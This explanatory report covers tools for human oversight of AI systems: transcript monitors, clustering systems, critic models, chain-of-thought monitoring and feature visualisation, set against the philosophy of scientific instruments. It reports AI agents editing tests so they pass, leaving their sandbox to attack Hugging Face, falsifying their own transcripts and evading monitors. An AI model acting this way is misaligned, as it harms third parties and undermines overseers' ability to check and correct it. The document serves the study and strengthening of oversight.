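# Tools that show human overseers what they cannot perceive in AI systems

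## What overseers cannot perceive, and three ways a tool can help

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. The overseer may be an engineer at the company that built the system, an employee of a firm that uses it, or an outside evaluator. Many of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to carry out tasks as assistants. Because a network's abilities come from training and are not programmed part by part, an overseer can learn very little about what the system will do from its source code. The overseer must instead look at the system's behaviour, or at the numbers inside the network while it runs, and people are badly equipped to do either without tools. Philosophers of science have long argued about what instruments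 such as the telescope give their users, and their distinctions apply at least partly to the tools of AI oversight.

### One agent, three obstacles

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files on its own, to find out why its billing software fails every night. For several hours, the agent opens files, runs commands, receives error messages and writes out its reasoning between actions. The transcript, which is the readable record of all this, is 600,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, an overseer would need 40 hours to read it, a full working week. Partway through, the agent stops repairing the software and edits the test that checks it, so that the test passes whatever the software does. Any programmer who saw that edit would understand it at once, but nobody will see it because there is too much text to read.

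A transcript also leaves out most of what happens in the network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of stages known as layers. After each layer the network holds a list of numbers for each position in the text. That list is an activation. In large models it has thousands of entries, but four are enough to show the problem. Let the activation at the word "test" be

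a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2)

while the agent is repairing the software, and

b = (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7)

at the same word, after the same layer, when the agent is rewriting the test. Nobody can tell from the two lists which of them goes with the tampering.

A feature is a property that activations represent, and researchers often model it as a direction, that is, as another list of the same length. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. Take the direction d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and let it stand for "interfering with a check":

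a · d = 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.10

b · d = 0.65 + 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.35 = 1.10

The feature is almost absent from a and strong in b. All four entries differ by half a unit between the two lists, so the feature is spread across all four numbers. The same list can also hold other features. The direction e = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which represents "this is about billing", gives 0.80 for both a and b because the subject is the same.

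The example is easier than a real case because it supplies d and its meaning in advance. In a real network, somebody has to find the directions and then work out what they represent, and the idea that features are directions is itself a working assumption. A real network also produces far more numbers. If the agent's 600,000 words make 800,000 tokens, and the model has 60 layers with 5,000 numbers in each activation, the shift produces 48 million activations and 240 billion numbers. The main problem, though, is that an overseer given only the numbers couldn't tell what they mean, even with just the four in b and a year to study them.

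The toy features had English names, but training doesn't guarantee that a network's features will. A network learns to respond to whatever regularities in its data help it predict, and some of these may not match any object, word or concept that people have. For example, a third direction might score high on fifty passages in which no reader can find anything in common. A tool could print the passages side by side or graph the scores, and the overseer still would not recognise the pattern.

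### Humphreys's three kinds of enhancement

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys addressed a related problem in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), before language models needed oversight. He argued that computational methods have enlarged what people can do with mathematical models, much as scientific instruments have enlarged their access to the physical world. He distinguished three ways a device can extend people's abilities. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, a doctoral dissertation with Humphreys on its committee, quotes the three definitions and discusses each.

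Extrapolation expands the range of an ability people already have. The standard example is the optical telescope, which lets people see things too far away for the naked eye. Conversion takes something one sense can perceive and puts it into a form that another sense can perceive. Alvarado's example is sheet music, which a performer turns from marks on paper into sound. A sound spectrograph does the reverse, turning sound into an image, such as a graph of a bird's song that plots pitch against time.

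Augmentation gives people access to features of the world that they are "not naturally equipped to detect in their original form". A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer is an example. Inside a strong magnet, the nuclei of certain atoms absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them. Humans cannot sense any of this, but a chemist can use the pattern of frequencies to work out the structure of a molecule. In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell (2019) uses the case of NMR to consider the norms for judging a detection instrument's reliability, and asks whether they also apply to machine learning.

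The chemist does not perceive the nuclei's behaviour either, only a curve on a screen. Humphreys allows for this. According to Alvarado, he holds that augmentation happens mainly through the other kinds of enhancement, above all conversion. The categories therefore overlapped from the start, and a device that converts something may also augment. To tell whether it does, one has to ask what people could have done with the thing in its original form.

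From here on, this report uses "extension" for extrapolation and "detection of imperceptible features" for augmentation. It keeps the term "conversion" but widens its meaning, because Humphreys's wording requires that some human sense could reach the original phenomenon, and no sense reaches an activation. The phase-contrast microscope is an example of conversion in this wider sense. As Toon (2014) explains in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, it turns differences in refractive index between the parts of a specimen into differences in brightness, which makes transparent structures visible. This counts as augmentation on Humphreys's strict wording, but for oversight it is more useful to classify a tool by whether an overseer could recognise the property it reports. A tool that reports that activation b relates to interfering with a check performs conversion, because an overseer can recognise such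 interference in a transcript. A tool that picks out the direction behind the fifty unrelated passages detects an imperceptible feature.

Alvarado classes such devices as epistemic enhancers, Humphreys's term for artefacts that improve people's ability to gain knowledge. The term covers calculators but not bulldozers. Many of these devices belong to more than one of the three kinds. A computer simulation extends people's existing ability to calculate, and it also converts the computed values when it displays them as coloured patches on a grid. This point about hybrids does not depend on Alvarado's larger claim that simulations are instruments and neither models nor experiments, which is not generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, describes that view as an outlier because it concentrates narrowly on the artefact.

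Humphreys doubted that computers had yet achieved augmentation in mathematics. He thought they solve equations that people cannot solve in practice because they are faster, and he counted speed as extension. Alvarado (2021), in an article also called *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, disagrees. He points out that calculus notation and the statistical average are ways of representing things, and that both opened up areas of knowledge people had not been able to reach. The average supports his case well, because it is a property of a whole collection that nobody ever perceives. Alvarado suggests that neural networks may likewise bring out relationships that people could not otherwise have imagined. If he is right, a tool that starts as an extension, by counting and calculating at scale, can go beyond extension and detect something new.

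In the notes to *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, Alvarado (2023) writes that "enhancement" need not imply success, so a flawed or false model is still an epistemic enhancer even when it leads nobody to the truth. Sorting a tool into one of Humphreys's kinds therefore does not establish that the tool works. Alvarado also considers whether an automated system could itself count as a knower, with a kind of augmentation that humans cannot share. This would help an overseer little, because the overseer would still have to rely on the system's reports. He adds that telescopes that depend heavily on software pose an interesting question for the scheme. Systems whose workings come from training are harder still to fit into it.

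### Observing or inferring

Humphreys's three kinds all presuppose that an instrument puts people in touch with something. Scientific realists and constructive empiricists have long disputed whether it lets people observe that thing or only gives them grounds to infer it. If a tool lets an overseer observe the agent's network, an output showing that the network represents interference with a check counts as an observation of that fact. If not, the overseer observes only the output, such as a picture or a sentence on a screen, and any claim about the network is a hypothesis that needs support from elsewhere.

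Bas van Fraassen, the founder of constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are all true. A thing is observable if there are circumstances in which people would observe it with their unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller who came close enough would see them, but cells and microbes are not, because no change of place would bring them into view. Van Fraassen takes these limits from science itself, since physics treats the human body as a measuring apparatus with a limited range. He recommends suspending judgement about what lies beyond that range, rather than denying that it exists.

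According to Toon, van Fraassen regards the microscope as a machine that produces new visible phenomena rather than as a window. His most persuasive argument compares its images to rainbows. People standing together can all see a rainbow, point to it and photograph it, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky. So an image can be stable, public and recordable by a camera without any object that looks like it. This is a serious warning for anyone who builds displays of a network's internals. If every member of a team sees the same striking picture, and sees it again on the next run, the display is repeatable, but that isn't enough to show that the network contains what the picture seems to show.

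Ian Hacking replied, in part, that people manipulate specimens under microscopes as well as look at them. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell watches the glass needle go through the cell wall and sees the fluid come out as she turns a screw. Nobody can do anything comparable to a rainbow, which retreats as one walks towards it. Hacking also pointed to the tiny labelled grids that help microscopists keep their place on a specimen. A technician draws the grid large, shrinks it until it is too small to see, and then finds the same grid with the same labels under the lens. A constructive empiricist can reply to both examples that he need only believe that certain hand movements precede certain changes in the image, and that whether the technician really made a tiny grid is part of what is in dispute. This answer is consistent, but it becomes harder to maintain as the interventions grow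 more varied and more of them succeed.

Hacking's other argument rests on agreement between instruments. An electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope depend on different physical processes, yet they often show the same structures in a cell. If those structures were by-products of the instruments, Hacking wrote, the match would be "a preposterous coincidence". Critics answered that this is an inference to the best explanation, which moves from "this would explain the evidence best" to "this is true", and van Fraassen rejects all inferences of that form. Hacking denied that he was making one. Toon thinks the critics have the stronger case, and that the two sides are therefore back to their general disagreement. The objection matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher, because doctors and accident investigators infer to the best explanation all the time, and somebody who has to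 decide today whether an agent is safe to run can hardly avoid doing the same. But she does have to check that her tools differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Two microscopes with the same lens flaw would produce the same error, and so might two monitoring tools that learned from the same data.

### Toon's argument from extended perception

Other realists have argued that the limits of observation are not fixed. Grover Maxwell imagined a human mutant who can see ultraviolet light or X-rays, and concluded that nothing is unobservable in principle. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable to us, and we lack the mutant's vision. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope over the left eye, and asked why they may believe in viruses while a human with the same device strapped on may not. Van Fraassen answered that it depends on whether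 we accept the humanoids as persons and members of our community of inquirers. If we do, "us" includes them, and what they can observe counts as observable. If we do not, to assume that their eyes connect them to viruses is to assume what the realist set out to prove.

Adam Toon claims that the humanoids are already here. He starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. Under their parity principle, a process that would count as mental inside the head should also count as mental outside it. Toon applies this argument to instruments.

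1. A scientist can detect some object, such as a microbe, with a microscope and cannot detect it without one.
2. If a Martian had the same mechanism inside its head, everyone would agree that the mechanism belonged to the Martian's perception.
3. The only difference between the Martian and the scientist is where the mechanism sits, and by the parity principle location does not count.
4. So the microscope belongs to the scientist's perception while she uses it, and microbes are observable for her.

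The argument grants van Fraassen that knowledge stops where human perception stops, and disputes only where perception stops. It relies neither on inference to the best explanation, which Hacking's critics had objected to, nor on how it feels to look through a microscope. Paul Teller had stressed that experienced microscopists feel they see the cell itself and no intermediate image, but van Fraassen answered that such feelings can mislead.

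Toon considers several objections to his argument, though he leaves aside the controversy over the extended mind thesis itself. One might doubt that the Martian really sees microbes, because microscopes rely on different physics from the eye, as the phase-contrast microscope shows. Toon replies that the argument needs only some form of perception, whether or not it counts as sight. Another objection is that Clark and Chalmers required a device to be constantly available and its user to accept its results without question, and few scientists treat an instrument that way. Toon replies that a Martian whose special eye worked only after a good meal, and who sometimes distrusted it, would still perceive with it, though he admits that without the requirement too many things may count as part of the mind. Finally, we readily admit people who use microscopes into the community of inquirers, but it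 is stranger to admit a person who partly consists of one. Toon cannot show that we must admit such a person, and argues only that van Fraassen has given no criterion for membership that would rule it out.

For AI oversight tools, the weak point of the argument is its first premise, which assumes that the instrument detects the object. Hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts this of a light microscope, and the Martian example is then a good reason to call the detection perception. But it is in doubt for a new tool that looks inside a network, and the parity principle cannot show that such a tool works. Toon himself claims to address only how far observation reaches, not whether belief should stop there.

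### What gives anyone the right to trust an instrument

People rely on their eyes and on what others tell them without first gathering evidence that either is reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge calls this an epistemic entitlement, a right to believe something without justification unless there is reason to doubt it. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, and later Claus Beisbart, used the same idea to defend computer simulations. Simulations are too complex for any one person to check, and experts build them by trustworthy methods, so on this view a user may rely on the results much as she relies on a witness.

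John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reject the extension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that turning sound mathematics into a finished device takes many steps of translation, approximation and engineering, any of which can introduce an error even when the mathematics is correct. The rules of arithmetic are correct too, but we still look at a person's record before trusting their calculations. Alvarado says that a driver may go on green without investigating the other drivers, but a scientist who accepted an instrument's readings on that basis would be like someone consulting an oracle. Defenders of entitlement can fairly answer that nobody checks everything, and that a laboratory that tried to would never finish an experiment. Their answer is strongest for instruments with a long record of use. Symons and Alvarado have the better argument about overseers' tools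 for looking inside networks, because those tools are new.

Van Fraassen's example of Jupiter's moons is useful even to people who reject his philosophy. An overseer cannot go anywhere to see with her own eyes that activation b represents interference with a check. To believe a tool that reports this, she needs the kinds of evidence Hacking described, namely interventions that change the agent's behaviour as predicted and agreement with tools that work on other principles. But if a program flags one line in a transcript of 600,000 words as tampering, she can open the file and read that line.

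## Reading more text than people can read: transcript analysis and monitors

An overseer with forty hours to spare could find the edited test in the billing agent's transcript herself. A program that finds it in a few minutes adds only speed, which Humphreys counted as extension. In practice, overseers need such programs because they have far more than one transcript to read.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what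 they found and how they read the record. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The record included a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries. Many of these were fragments of files, and after software reassembled them, the board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, the transcripts alone contained about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them.

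### What the models read and what the people read

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, do most of the reading. They ran twelve "classifier sweeps" over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents without benefiting the helper's own task. Long transcripts don't fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the model read them one window at a time. For each window, it listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in them, assigned them to a subcategory where one applied, and rated their importance from 1 to 5, justifying each rating.

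An "analysis agent", GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It went back to some of the transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions. For simpler jobs, the investigators used fixed text patterns to sort the board's messages into categories such as questions, results and coordination, mostly by their opening letters.

The three investigators read many of the messages and chunks of many transcripts. An analysis agent had usually picked the chunks, but the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could keep up with. For three of the twelve sweeps, they had no time to read and use much of the output.

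### How the investigators checked the results

The most convincing checks compared results with known answers. To find out whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent find where in the transcripts each one was written. It found the exact action for 93 and, they believe, the author of six more. In an earlier test, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, they could trace three of 15 messages about the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set.

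The investigators tested their timeline in a similar way. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they had estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to recover them from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

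Questions of judgement had no answer key, and the investigators took some time to catch several mistakes on them. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep specifically for this falsification led the investigators to at least 96 cases. A sweep can evidently miss a behaviour that its instructions do not spell out, even when they spell out a closely related one.

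GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the earlier account might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was. Two copies of one language model are less independent than Hacking's two microscopes. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, as about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying to them, but they say they cannot rule it out.

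They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without those agents. Both claims are plausible. An overseer who reads the report should treat its findings differently according to how they can be checked. If a sweep reports that an agent did something, a person can check the transcript. But the report also concludes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide their actions from people, and no single passage can confirm that, because it depends on how much the sweeps missed.

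### Summarising, grouping and sampling

Companies used the same general procedure before 2026 on ordinary conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, a model answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done.
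2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A method called k-means then groups them. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
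4. The system arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.
5. An analyst browses the groups on a map, perhaps colouring them by how often Claude refused to help, and looks into any that seem odd.

Anthropic put the cost of running Clio at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats from a known set of categories. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio's steps work together, but accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which don't come from a tidy list of topics.

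Clio was useful for oversight when it exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. A reviewer who read one of these conversations could easily have mistaken it for ordinary writing help. The abuse was visible only across many accounts doing the same thing, which makes it similar to Alvarado's example of the average. Clio still counts as an extension here, because an analyst who sees the group on the screen immediately recognizes what it is.

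To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that is too small or comes from too few accounts, so one person doing something dangerous will not show up. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to detect misuse, and it uses Clio to find where they flag too much or too little.

Overseers need somewhat different tools for AI agents than for chat assistants, because one agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *Analyzing long agent transcripts* points out. That 2025 post introduced Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains Docent's newer workflow, in which users build an investigation out of small steps. For example, a query might select 100 transcripts. A model then reads each one separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, why. Another query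 collects the answers, and one more model call groups them by cause. Users can look at the instructions and results of every step, and they can require the program to wait for approval before a model reads anything.

This makes the procedure much easier to check, but it cannot restore an important detail that the model reading a transcript left out, because the model that groups the answers receives only the answers. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague for consistent answers, and Transluce offers a way to refine such a question into detailed rules that a model can apply, and a way for people to record their own judgements of particular runs. For broad questions about why agents fail, Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends grouping the failures, then subdividing the groups until they are specific enough for a developer to act on.

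Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to Transluce's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for the older one. Transluce attributed the drop to these timeouts rather than to the newer model being worse at the tasks. A sceptic can check this explanation without trusting Docent by counting the runs that hit the time limit.

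### Why most alarms can be false

Unlike investigators, who study a record after they know something went wrong, a monitor usually has to search material in which nearly everything is fine. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company monitors all use of Astra outside OpenAI that involves tools. At that scale, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

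Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The share of flags that are real is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.0089

or less than 1%. If a person takes five minutes over each flag, the pile takes about 840 hours to clear, which is 21 working weeks, and on average she reads 111 false alarms for every real case. She may well stop paying attention before she gets to one.

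The next table shows what happens if the company improves the monitor or passes each flagged transcript to a second monitor that also catches 90% of bad transcripts.

| Arrangement | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| It catches every bad transcript | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01% of good ones | 90 | 100 | 47% |
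| A second monitor makes unrelated mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| A second monitor repeats half the false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, while catching more of the bad transcripts has little effect on it. A second monitor can cut false alarms with just nine more missed cases, but only if its mistakes are largely unrelated to the first monitor's. Two copies of the same model, reading the same text with similar instructions, may be much closer to the last row.

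The same monitor would do very well on the Hugging Face transcripts. If 700 of the 1,300 show agents taking part in the attack, it flags 630 of those and wrongly flags six others, so 99% of its flags are correct. Rare behaviour is harder to flag accurately, even in that collection. When Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening, they got ten hits and judged only three to six of them genuine. People can read all ten hits, but with 10,000 the company has to rank them, as the investigators did with their ratings from 1 to 5, and accept that nobody will read the lowest-ranked ones.

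Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. In the example, the 989,911 transcripts that the monitor did not flag include ten bad ones, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. To estimate how many bad transcripts its monitor misses, a company will usually have to plant some and count how many the monitor flags.

### Whether people judge better with help

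OpenAI used planted errors of this kind to study how a model can help human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes comments on mistakes in code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

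Contractors then reviewed code with and without CriticGPT's comments. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Those with CriticGPT's help started from a review it had filled in, and could keep, change or delete its comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Other contractors rated the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

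People reviewing with CriticGPT's help covered the serious problems more fully than people working alone. They also included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did on its own, though more than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, and their main contribution was removing some of its false claims.

McAleese and colleagues think the unaided contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser degree because they lacked specialised knowledge. With more time, contractors could write longer reviews without the model's help. Their lack of knowledge is a bigger problem for oversight, because a contractor who has never used a particular software library may be unable to tell whether a comment about it is right.

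OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap is impressive but hard to interpret, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already criticised, and reviewers could see the criticism. The main experiment is also limited, because the code samples were short and planted bugs differ from those that models produce by themselves. Reviewing a few dozen lines of Python is also very different from judging an agent that has worked for several days.

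More recent experiments tested help from AI systems that might themselves be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking whether sentences were true, using sentences on which the AI was unsure of its own ratings. On these, the assistant was less accurate than the people it was meant to help. It might therefore mislead them, or they might sensibly ignore it. It could also help despite its wrong verdicts, because it supplied search results and website quotations that people could assess for themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had two groups check long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and gave one group research guidance that GPT-4 had also written. If a model is wrong about something, its advice on where to look may well reflect the same mistake. Both designs suggest that an experiment should separate the evidence a model provides from the conclusion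 it draws. A monitor that quotes the suspicious line is more useful to an overseer than one that gives only a score.

### When the written reasoning is incomplete

An agent's chain of thought is often the best evidence of why it did something. Wijk and colleagues used it to conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scoring program worked, and that they often recognised that this was outside their task. One agent wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

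People routinely judge one another by their stated reasons, and a monitor that reads millions of such statements extends that ability to more text than people can read. If the reasoning behind an action is not in the text, the monitor will not find it there, and neither would a person with enough time to read everything. Reading the chain of thought therefore extends people's ability to judge reasons only as long as the written reasoning reflects the reasoning that produced the action.

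There is some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer on hard problems. A model that works through a long problem in writing uses its earlier steps to produce the later ones, so it cannot leave out much without doing worse. On an easy task, it may not need to write anything down. Even for hard problems, this may not remain true as models change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

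OpenAI reports that monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can tell from the available text what a model is doing, is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes a more detailed document that OpenAI published alongside the model, which describes the decrease as "substantial" and present at most output lengths. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra and treats the rise as an improvement. The rise is bad for oversight, because a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what it is doing when the model can shape that reasoning more easily.

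When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers from this that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

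However, reduced monitorability makes some of the encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could reflect a less revealing chain of thought rather than better behaviour. The conclusion that the Hugging Face agents rarely wanted to deceive people has a similar weakness. It assumes that the agents would have written down any deceptive reasoning and that GPT-5.6 Sol would have noticed it.

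A reliable record shows what an agent did, whatever the agent wrote about it. If the billing agent's chain of thought mentioned only routine repairs, a monitor that compared files before and after would still find the edited test. The overseer would then know what the agent had done but would have to guess whether it had meant to deceive anyone or had misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI says the Astra results show the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. To detect states that a model does not write down, such techniques have to start from its activations.

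## Turning a network's internal numbers into images and sound

The oldest tools for inspecting activations turn them into pictures. Researchers developed them for image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "cat" or "airplane", years before companies had AI agents to oversee. If one of a classifier's internal numbers rises whenever a photograph contains a curve, a conversion tool of this kind can display a curve, which anyone can recognise. The history of these tools is useful to overseers mainly because researchers later tested the pictures, often with discouraging results.

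### Drawing what a neuron responds to

A neuron is the unit of a network that produces one of the numbers in an activation. To learn what makes that number large, one could search a collection of photographs for those with the highest values. But if the top results all show clocks, the neuron might respond to clocks or only to the curved edge of a clock face. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by building an image from scratch:

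1. Choose a neuron and start with an image of random noise.
2. For every pixel, calculate how much the neuron's response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the response is very strong.

This procedure is called gradient ascent. It resembles training a network, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, except that the image changes and the network stays fixed.

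Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, and a neuron's response to it is 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2x₄. For the noise (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), the response is −0.2. The gradient is (2, 1, −1, −2), and adding a tenth of it gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), with a response of 0.8. A second step gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1), with a response of 1.8. The row now fades from light to dark, which is the pattern this neuron responds to. In a real network, the gradient depends on the image, so the program recalculates it at every step.

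On a real classifier this simple version usually fails. It produces what *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls a neural network optical illusion, an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's response to image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and x* is the image with the best total. Each step becomes

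x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where η is the step size. One common choice for R, which *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also uses, is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise, but it suppresses real edges too. In the four-pixel example it rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the correct pattern appears.

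Other methods shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements remain. Still others train a second network on real photographs and use it to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study. Researchers also choose penalties partly by looking at the pictures and adjusting the settings. Explainable Intelligent Systems, in an essay on the method, asks what goal this adjustment serves, since researchers do not fix the procedure in advance. A picture can therefore look meaningful partly because researchers kept the settings that made pictures look that way.

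### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-known successes came from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared such work to early microscopy and proposed studying networks neuron by neuron. It described a family of neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Gradient ascent on any of them reliably produces images of curves.

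Olah and colleagues supplemented those pictures with other tests. They checked which photographs activated the neurons, and they drew artificial curves, straight lines and corners to compare the responses. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew. The weights on the connections into the neurons were laid out in the shape of a curve, and the connections out of them led to neurons for circles and spirals. Finally, they built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Hacking wanted this kind of varied evidence for microscopes, and here it makes a strong case that the neurons detect curves.

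A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, looked more closely at one neuron in the family. Co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. His labels matched the strong responses well. Weak responses were far more common and harder to interpret, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average output. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. Some of the images did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. In those cases the neuron detected curves better than he did, so displaying its response would extend people's own ability to see curves, as well as turn the network's internal numbers into something they can perceive.

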